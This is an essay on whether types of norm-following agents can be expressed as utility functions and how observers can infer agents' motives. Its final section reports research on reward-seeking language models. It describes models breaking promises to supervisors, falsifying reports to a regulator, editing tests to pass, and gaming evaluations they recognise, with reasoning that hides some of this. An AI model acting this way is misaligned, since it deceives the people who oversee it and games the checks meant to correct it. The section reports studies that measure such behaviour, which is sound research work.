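Researchers in reinforcement learning have studied a closely related question. In reinforcement learning, a program receives a number, called a reward, after each action and learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward usually depends only on the current situation and action, not on earlier events, in which case it is called a Markov reward.

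In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks a designer can express with a Markov reward. The designer may specify a task by listing acceptable policies (rules for what to do in each situation), ranking policies, or ranking sequences of events. Abel and colleagues found tasks that no Markov reward can express, as well as efficient algorithms that check whether a suitable reward exists and construct one if it does.

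A reward can fail to express a preference. Suppose the network wants the courier to log its stops both in the morning and in the afternoon, or at neither time, because half a day's records are useless. The total rewards for "both" and "neither" must then tie for the highest. But the totals for "morning only" and "afternoon only" combine the same four rewards differently, so their sum equals the sum of the other two totals, and they cannot both be lower. The same arithmetic ruled out a sum for the selfish courier.

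The difficulty disappears if the afternoon's reward can depend on what the courier did in the morning. Similarly, a reward can make a reciprocating courier report Ash's parcels and ignore Birch's only if the courier's current situation includes a record of who helped it.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses a failure with a different cause, in which two policies differ only in a situation that neither ever reaches. For example, two couriers might never enter the old town, though one would give way to medical carriers there and the other would push past them. A designer may well prefer the first courier, but no reward can express that preference because both couriers receive exactly the same rewards.

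Goals with limits are also a problem for a single utility function. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that several drives are not in themselves an obstacle, because a fixed formula can combine them into one number. But a goal such as gathering food while staying within a risk budget can be an obstacle, because the best policy may have to be random.

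Suppose the courier gains 3 more by pushing past a medical carrier than by giving way, and the network allows it to push past on at most half of all mornings. A courier with no memory of earlier mornings does best under this limit by tossing a coin each morning. If a penalty in the reward replaces the limit, the courier does best to push past every time when the penalty is below 3, and never when it is above 3. At exactly 3, all policies are equally good, so no penalty makes the coin toss the single best policy.

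Weighted sums can also rule out compromises. Suppose one plan scores 10 for punctuality and 0 for compliance, a second scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 and 4. If the weights add up to 1, the third plan always totals 4, and one of the others totals at least 5. The courier would never choose the compromise, but it would if it ranked each plan by the lower of its two scores.

Using separate reward signals avoids some of these limits. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that several such signals can pick out any chosen set of deterministic policies. Shakerinava and colleagues found that an agent's best policies keep many of the convenient properties of the single-reward case if it ranks its signals in strict order of priority, but lose them if it maximises one signal subject to limits on the others.

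### Whether importance is utility in disguise

A supporter of the utility account could object that the types were never an alternative to it, because an agent assigns each of its goals a number for importance and complies when one number exceeds another. This is partly right, since importance is a kind of utility for goals.

Under the thesis's rule, however, only the order of the numbers matters, whereas a sum also depends on their sizes. Economists call utility ordinal if only the order matters and cardinal if the sizes matter too.

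López y López treats the choice between the two rules as irrelevant to her purposes, but the selfish courier complies with X and Y under one rule and refuses both under the other.

Importance also does not determine an agent's type. The pressured, opportunistic and selfish couriers give the same goals the same importance, but differ in which of H, P and W they compare. A utility function could include this difference, for example by ignoring all gains, but the type would still be there as a description of the function.

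A utility function can represent changes of motivation more easily. In *Normative Agent Reasoning in Dynamic Societies*, López y López and colleagues describe an agent that enters a society to satisfy an important goal and leaves once the goal matters less. A utility function can represent this agent if it takes the agent's current motivations as an input, but a fixed ranking of staying and leaving cannot.

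### Commitment and consequentialising

Economists and philosophers have had much the same dispute about people. *Rational Fools* (1977), by the economist Amartya Sen (not the computer scientist whose rule for granting favours appeared earlier), criticised the assumption that people act only from self-interest. It distinguished sympathy from commitment. Someone who helps a stranger because the stranger's distress upsets them acts from sympathy, and so improves their own welfare too. Someone who acts from commitment chooses an option that they expect to leave them worse off than another available option.

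Sen also saw how a defender of self-interest could avoid the objection. If economists define a person's interests by what the person chooses, everyone who chooses consistently pursues their own interests, whether they are an egoist or an altruist. The claim that people are self-interested then survives only because no consistent behaviour could contradict it, and the same is true of the utility function of ones and zeros.

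*Rational Choice Theory, Commitment, and Toward a Rational Basis for Quitting Smoking* interprets Sen's concept of commitment as casting doubt on the whole project of representing economic behaviour as utility maximisation. The courier's case doesn't support a conclusion that strong. If its weight k is 3.5, the courier gives way to medical carriers because 5 + 3.5 exceeds 8, so the sum represents its choice correctly. The sum is the same whether k stands for the satisfaction of following a rule or for a duty that the courier fulfils at a loss. With commitment, utility no longer tracks welfare, but it still represents choice.

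In ethics, the dispute concerns consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best outcome. Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, gives a recipe for converting rival theories into consequentialist ones. Any factor that affects whether an act is right in the rival theory affects how good the outcome is in the converted theory. If a theory forbids breaking promises, the converted theory ranks outcomes lower if you have broken a promise. Applied to the fearful courier, the recipe ranks outcomes lower if the courier has ignored a threat, even an empty one.

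Portmore argues that the recipe works for any plausible theory. Brown disagrees in *Consequentialize This* (2011). One of his examples is a theory that allows real dilemmas, in which every available act is wrong. The recipe can't reproduce such a theory because at least one of any finite number of outcomes is best, so a consequentialist always has a permissible act.

The social courier that carries medicines during school hours breaks a rule whichever route it takes. A utility function can rank one route above the other or make them equally good, but it cannot make both wrong.

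Schroeder (2017), in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, assumes that we can convert a theory into consequentialist form, and thinks it more important to ask whether we should. The answer depends on the purpose of the conversion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three consequentialising projects and warns that many objections apply only to some of them.

Whether it helps to convert types into utilities depends on the designer's purpose. A utility function is the obvious tool for a designer who wants a courier that can plan under risk or trade rules off against earnings. But if the designer wants to know why the courier logs its stops, the word "fearful" is more informative than a function with a special penalty for ignoring empty threats.

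### Chances and degrees

A utility sum can easily express some behaviour that fits none of the types. For example, López y López's model ignores the size of a fine, because in that model a punishment either hinders a goal or does not.

A designer could work around this by splitting the courier's budget into several goals, such as losing no more than £10 (importance 2), no more than £50 (importance 5) and no more than £200 (importance 9). A £30 fine for pushing past a medical carrier would then hinder only the first goal, so P would be 2. A £100 fine would raise P to 5, and a £300 fine would raise it to 9, which is more than the 8 for the noon delivery. The pressured courier would now give way if the fine were large enough, as agents do under Dignum's rule. It would still misjudge a series of small fines, because it considers one norm at a time. Ten fines of £30 add up to £300, but the courier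 would set P to 2 for each.

Probabilities are harder to add. In the thesis, a goal is a set of perceivable features of the world, and the courier cannot perceive the chance of a fine the way it perceives a parcel at an address. The selfish courier therefore refuses late changes under N5 whether the inspector fines every offender or one in a hundred.

Weighting importance by probability would require cardinal numbers, as the 80% threshold for N5 did. Once the courier has such numbers, it can add them.

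## Can the types be told apart by watching agents?

The operator of an open society usually cannot read the programs of the agents that join it, but it can record which norms they follow and try to work out why. This looks easy with the courier's five norms, because each type, and the utility sum, produces a different record.

| Courier | N1: give way | N2: log stops | N3: report parcels | N4: long route | N5: refuse changes |
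|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social | C | C | C | C | C |
| Fearful | C | C | R | C | C |
| Greedy | R | C | R | C | R |
| Rebellious | R | R | R | R | R |
| Pressured | R | R | R | R | C |
| Opportunistic | R | C | R | R | R |
| Selfish | R | C | R | R | C |
| Social-selfish | R | C | C | R | C |
| Social-rebellious | R | C | C | R | R |
| Utility sum | R | C | R | C | C |

Imitating and reciprocating couriers are missing because their decisions depend on what other couriers have done, so a simple imitator could leave any record.

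The operator needs all five norms to tell the types apart. Without N1, the fearful courier and the utility sum would look the same. N2 separates the pressured courier from the selfish one, N3 the social from the fearful, N4 the selfish from the utility sum, and N5 the selfish from the opportunistic. Many rows differ in only one decision, so a single recording error can lead to the wrong type.

Five yes-or-no decisions can produce 32 records, and 22 of them match none of the ten descriptions in the table. For example, giving way to medical carriers but ignoring the other four norms would rule out all ten for a courier. But this test works only because the operator knows the courier's goals and what each is worth, and because the courier believes every sanction will be applied and never changes type.

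### Unknown goals, importances and beliefs

Suppose a pressured courier does use the drivers' lounge. Losing the lounge would now hinder one of its goals, so it logs its stops. Its record then matches a selfish courier's, so an operator who does not know about the lounge will misclassify it.

Getting a goal's importance wrong does more damage. So far the budget has had an importance of 5. If its importance is actually 9, it outranks the noon delivery (8), and avoiding a fine becomes a good reason to give way or take the long route.

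| Courier | Record if the budget is worth 5 (N1 to N5) | Record if it is worth 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Social | C C C C C | C C C C C |
| Social-selfish | R C C R C | C C C C C |
| Fearful | C C R C C | C C R C C |
| Selfish | R C R R C | C C R C C |
| Utility sum | R C R C C | C C R C C |

One changed number makes the social-selfish courier look social, and makes the selfish courier and the utility sum look fearful.

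If the operator knows the three goals but not how important each one is, a selfish courier can leave five different records. Four of these are the rows for fearful, greedy, opportunistic and selfish couriers, and none is the utility sum's record. If a selfish courier pushes past medical carriers, its budget cannot matter more to it than its delivery. If it then takes the long route, its rating must matter more than its delivery, and so more than its budget. A courier with those priorities would accept late changes to protect its rating. So a courier that refuses N1 and complies with N4 and N5 is not selfish, however important each goal is to it.

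The utility sum is harder to identify from behavior. If the importances are unknown, it can produce all five of the selfish courier's records and one more. If the sum also includes a personal weight k for following norms, which may be negative, it can produce 18 of the 32 records, including every row of the first table. For example, a courier with a delivery worth 4, a budget worth 7, a rating worth 1 and a k of −5 complies only with N5, as the pressured courier does.

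Some records still fit no courier in the table. N4 puts the same delivery at risk as N1 and carries the same fine, but it also adds a commendation. So none of the couriers would give way under N1 and refuse the long route under N4, whatever their goals were worth.

Agents' doubts about enforcement make the types even harder to tell apart. If a selfish courier thinks there is only a 50% chance of a fine for late changes, it accepts the changes and looks opportunistic, while a pressured courier with the same doubt looks rebellious. López y López notes a similar ambiguity in whole societies, where agents may disobey because the norms keep conflicting with their goals or because they do not care about the punishments and rewards. An operator therefore cannot tell from a low compliance rate whether to change the norms or the sanctions.

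### A different strategy for every norm

A type pairs one strategy for conflicting norms with one for the rest. Seven strategies do not depend on other agents (counting selfishness as one), so they give 49 pairs. These pairs produce only 12 different records on the five norms, even when the operator knows every importance value. Eight pairs produce the selfish record, including the one that is fearful about harmless norms and pressured about conflicting ones.

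The more serious objection is that there is no obvious reason to stop at two strategies. People may be social about ambulances and selfish about parking. The theory has no rule for assigning strategies to norms, so a courier could use a different one for each norm. The social and rebellious strategies alone could then reproduce all 32 records. The typology would fit any courier, and knowing how a courier handled four norms would not help predict how it handles the fifth.

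A defender of the typology could group the norms before observing the agent. The operator might predict that a courier uses one strategy for norms that protect lives and another for commercial norms, and then observe how the courier responds to several norms of each kind. A courier that obeyed only half of the life-saving norms, in a way its strategy could not explain, would refute the prediction. An operator who groups the norms afterwards can always find a grouping that fits the observations.

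### What revealed preference adds

The utility account has the same weakness if utility can depend on anything. Economists partly address this with revealed preference theory, which Paul Samuelson began in 1938. They infer preferences from choices and look for choices that contradict each other.

Suppose the courier sets aside 60 minutes a day for two duties, giving way and reporting parcels, and prefers to do more of each. On Monday giving way takes 10 minutes and a report takes 5, and the courier gives way five times and files two reports. On Tuesday giving way takes 5 minutes and a report takes 10, and it gives way twice and files five reports. On either day it could have matched the other day's combination in 45 minutes, with 15 minutes left for more. Monday's choice therefore implies that the courier prefers Monday's combination to Tuesday's, and Tuesday's choice implies the opposite.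 No utility function that increases with both duties fits both choices.

Sydney Afriat proved the converse in 1967. If a finite list of such choices contains no contradiction, even across a long chain of comparisons, some utility function of this kind fits all of them.

The test depends on describing the options in terms that recur from day to day, such as the number of reports. If "a report on Monday" and "a report on Tuesday" count as unrelated goods, choices made on different days cannot contradict each other. Likewise, the social courier's choices under N1 and under a norm with the stakes swapped rule out a utility function that depends only on the courier's goals, but only if the options count as the same under both norms.

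Passing the test also reveals little about motive, because a courier that reports parcels out of duty could make the same consistent choices as one that reports them to impress its neighbours.

### Changing the sanctions

A better method is to change something that matters to one type of agent but not another, and predict which agents will behave differently. The operator could make these changes one at a time, starting from the original importances.

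| Change | Stops complying | Starts complying |
|---|---|---|
| N2: drop the threat about the lounge | fearful | nobody |
| N1: add a worthless badge as a reward | nobody | greedy |
| N2: drop the loading priority | greedy, opportunistic, selfish, utility sum | nobody |
| N4: drop the commendation | greedy, utility sum | nobody |
| N5: drop the fine | fearful, pressured, selfish, social-selfish, utility sum | nobody |
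| N5: keep the fine but halve its chance | pressured, selfish, social-selfish, utility sum | nobody |

The last row assumes that couriers that weigh punishments also take their chance into account.

These changes separate couriers whose records are the same. For example, the selfish and fearful couriers had the same record when the budget was worth 9. If the network drops the threat about the lounge, the fearful courier stops logging its stops, but the selfish one continues in order to get the loading priority. Likewise, if the network abolishes the fine, a social courier keeps giving way, but a social-selfish courier with a valuable budget does not.

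The operator still has to know something about the courier's goals. By dropping the lounge threat, the operator can identify a fearful courier only if the courier does not use the lounge. A change can also have effects the operator did not intend. If the network abolishes the fine for accepting late changes, a courier might conclude that the network no longer objects to late changes, and stop complying for that reason.

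Policy makers sometimes run such an experiment by accident. Pastrav and Dignum, in *Norms in social simulation*, describe what happened when Norway introduced fishing quotas in 1990 to protect its cod. Before then, many owners of small boats had fished only in autumn or spring. Young fishers with large debts had fished the most, then cut back as they repaid them and spent more time with their families. Policy makers assumed that fishers wanted as much profit as possible and needed a limit. But fishers who did not catch their full quota gradually lost it, so the small boats began to fish all year round.

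Fishers who were already maximising their profits would have had no spare months to fill. But the quota changed several things at once, so the jump in effort is weak evidence about motives by itself. The earlier pattern is stronger evidence, because people who only want profit have no reason to fish less once they have paid off a debt.

### What simulations of norms assume

Most simulations build in the agents' motives from the start and check whether the resulting society resembles a real one. In *Construct Validity and Theoretical Embeddedness of Agent-based Models of Normative Behaviour*, Xenitidou and Elsenbroich compare two well-known models with the categories of experimental social psychology. Psychologists distinguish obedience to an authority, conformity with a group, and compliance, which here has the narrower meaning of going along with a request while keeping one's own view.

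In Robert Axelrod's model, agents differ in how boldly they cheat and how readily they punish cheats. Punishing lowers an agent's own payoff, so agents gradually stop doing it and the norm collapses. The norm survives if agents also punish those who fail to punish. Xenitidou and Elsenbroich classify this as obedience. In Joshua Epstein's model, each agent adopts the majority norm among its neighbours, and consults fewer neighbours once it agrees with them. Xenitidou and Elsenbroich classify this as conformity.

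Both models can end with a group that follows a norm, one because agents fear punishment and the other because they copy each other. An observer who saw only the final group could not tell which model produced it. Removing punishment would distinguish them, because it would change nothing in Epstein's model, where agents never punish anyone.

Xenitidou and Elsenbroich conclude that no model yet captures compliance in their sense, though EMIL-A, a relative of the EMIL-I-A architecture described earlier, comes closest. Its agents can resist a norm for a while and adopt it slowly, but they are still motivated by a kind of punishment. The conclusion covers a large field but is based on a close examination of two models.

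### Inferring motives in a bargaining game

*The Value of Values and Norms in Social Simulation* (Mercuur, Dignum and Jonker, 2019) compares simulated motives with human data on the ultimatum game. In this game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. The human data cover 5,950 demands and replies from five experiments, with the sum of money scaled to 1,000.

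One kind of simulated agent was motivated only by money and learned from experience. A second weighed wealth against fairness, and a third followed the norm it inferred from the other players' behaviour. Each population played until its behaviour settled, and that behaviour was compared with how people played in their first round.

| Players | Average demand | Share of demands accepted |
|---|---|---|
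| People | 562 | 81% |
| Agents that want money | 551 | 60% |
| Agents with values | 561 | 82% |
| Agents that follow norms | 494 | 50% |

The agents with values match people almost exactly, but Mercuur and colleagues tuned two settings of that model to fit the human results, and only one for the money-seekers. The match shows only that a mixture of greed and fairness could have produced the human averages. The failure of the norm-followers is more informative, because they ended up accepting either about half of all demands or all of them, whatever starting behaviour the simulation gave them.

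Over ten rounds, people's demands rise slightly, while agents with fixed values never change theirs. Norm-followers reproduce the rise in demands but not the pattern of acceptances. A population with about 10 norm-followers among its 32 players comes close to human behavior in most rounds, but no mixture matches all of it. Proposers behave most like people when a large majority follow norms, and responders when a majority follow their values.

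That could mean the two roles call on different motives, which brings back the problem of a separate strategy for each situation. The next step proposed on the model's page in the Computational Model Library (2019) is a theory of when exactly people use norms instead of values.

These results concern averages over many players. Cavalcante Siebert, Mercuur and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms*, asked how well an observer could identify the motives of a single player. Their simulated proposer combines two demands:

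demand = w × (demand its values favour) + (1 − w) × (demand the norm favours)

The weight w, between 0 and 1, measures how much the proposer follows its own values. The norm's demand is halfway between the highest demand that others have accepted and the lowest they have refused.

Suppose others have accepted 580 and refused 720, so the norm is 650, and the proposer demands 600. It might want 600 and ignore the norm, want 550 and weigh its values and the norm equally, or want 500 and give its values a weight of one third and the norm two thirds. All three motives lead to the same demand. If the responder refuses it, the norm drops to 590 and the next demand will be 600, 570 or 560 respectively, which distinguishes the three motives.

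The observer in the experiment knew this formula and tried 19,392 combinations of settings. With fewer than four rounds of data, an average of about 69 combinations fitted equally well. With ten rounds, only 57.4% of the proposers had a single best-fitting combination, and further rounds did not raise that share much above 60%.

When the observer intervened by playing the responder and accepting or refusing demands in order to learn more, the share rose to 86.7% after about eight extra rounds. When it asked what the proposer would demand if an earlier reply had been different, the share reached 83.5% after about two questions. Setting the proposer's idea of the norm directly gave a unique answer 97% of the time.

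People's motives would be harder to infer, because the observer here knew exactly how the proposer decided, and the proposer made no mistakes and answered every hypothetical question correctly.

### People who follow pointless rules

Experiments on people can also remove most of the usual reasons to obey. *Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) reports four series of online experiments with 14,034 English-speaking participants. It attributes conformity to respect for rules in themselves, outside incentives, expectations about what others do and approve of, and concern for other people. In the baseline experiments, 55% to 70% of participants followed an arbitrary rule even though following it was costly and they acted anonymously.

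In the terms of the courier example, the rule hindered a goal and carried no sanction, so H was above zero while P and W were zero. Of the nine types in the first table, only the social one complies with such a norm. An agent using the plain utility sum also rejects it, but one using a sum with a large enough k accepts it. The result counts against the view that all compliance is fear of punishment or desire for reward, and also against the view that everyone is social, since at least 30% broke the rule.

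The experiment does not show why most people complied. Lucas Molleman, one of the researchers, says in the University of Amsterdam's *Why we follow rules even when no one's watching* (2025) that people act from a sincere belief in the legitimacy of rules and from a wish to meet others' expectations. The first motive would make them social agents, and the second is closer to imitation. To separate the two, an experimenter can keep the rule the same and vary what participants see others do. In *Group identity and peer effects in rule-following*, Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues study how peers influence people in a task of this kind, and whether it matters which group those peers belong to. Some participants may also have obeyed because an experimenter had set the rule, and anonymity does not remove the experimenter's authority.

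How people reach a decision might also help distinguish the types. Hoeft et al. (2025) contrast the economic view, in which a law is one more reason to weigh, with the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's view, in which people may weigh all their reasons this way when no law applies. They write that legal norms simplify the decision when the stakes are low. If so, somebody who has stopped weighing should decide quickly and ignore small changes in how much they lose by complying, whereas somebody with a finite k should react once that loss passes a threshold.

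### Language models and their graders

Companies train language models partly by reinforcement learning, with an automatic grader setting the reward. A model that tries to do what its developers intend and one that tries to score well with the grader will behave alike as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. As in the courier example, a social agent and a greedy one both follow a norm that carries a reward.

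Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believe. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader favors one thing and the developers want the opposite, and the other copy learned the reverse. If the copies then behave differently, the direction of the difference shows whether the model follows the grader or the developers.

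The test documents describe the wishes of both parties because, in early trials that described only one party's wishes, the models inferred that the others must want the same. A model that copied the grader's taste might then have been trying to serve its users. An operator who abolishes a fine has the same problem when couriers conclude that the rule has lapsed too.

The researchers applied the method to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then either keep its word or break it to finish the job.

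| What the documents taught | Early version: promises broken | Late version: promises broken |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty, and OpenAI's leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

The late version went against the leadership's wishes in most runs under both conditions. The gap between the conditions was 78 percentage points, compared with 16 for the early version. The pattern was the same in a second task, where the model could falsify reports to a regulator.

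Because honesty is a loaded subject, Højmark and colleagues also used matters of taste in programming, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. They tested every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law on four versions of o3, using 36 specially trained copies of each version. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the models' preference for the grader grew during training, while their preferences among the other three changed comparatively little. A general tendency to believe documents more readily would have changed those preferences as well.

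To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, each to please a known party. The method picked out the right party in nearly every comparison. The exception was the version trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader over users on three of the four tests. They attribute this to weak training of that version, partly because the original model already leaned towards the grader. That is plausible, but they also had to revise their documents and procedure many times to get reliable results. So if a new model showed no preference for its grader, it would be hard to know whether the model or the method was responsible.

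The results are clearer for models that had learned to cheat. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks until they learned to pass by editing the tests. On one matter of style, the average shift towards the grader was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the cheating version. For Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, it was 2 points for the original and 15 for the cheating version. The invented documents never mentioned the tricks the models used to cheat, so the models had learned something broader than those tricks.

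The o3 evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The definition of reward-seeking also covers two motives. A model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, or seek it to protect some other aim, such as avoiding modification. Models with either motive would follow the grader in every test described here, but they would behave differently once approval no longer served the other aim.

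A language model can also recognise a test. Some models, when told in the prompt that a grader and a user wanted different things, treated the conflict as a trap. One reasoned that it should side with the user because graders would reward that. Højmark and colleagues therefore planted the beliefs through training. The earlier experiment with fines for GPT-OSS-120B stated beliefs in the prompt, so it is more exposed to this problem. If a model cares about being watched, an experiment it recognises changes the chance of being seen as well as the sanction.

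Researchers can also look for the motive in a model's written reasoning. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two versions of o3 mentioned graders in 30 to 32% of their transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42%, so some of this behaviour doesn't show up in the written reasoning.

With an agent like the courier, the operator could identify the motive by reading the program, since a fearful courier's code checks whether a list of punishments is empty. A language model has no such line of code, but researchers can examine its internal activity. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, although neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model behaved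 differently and earned less reward in training, so the representation had been affecting its behavior.
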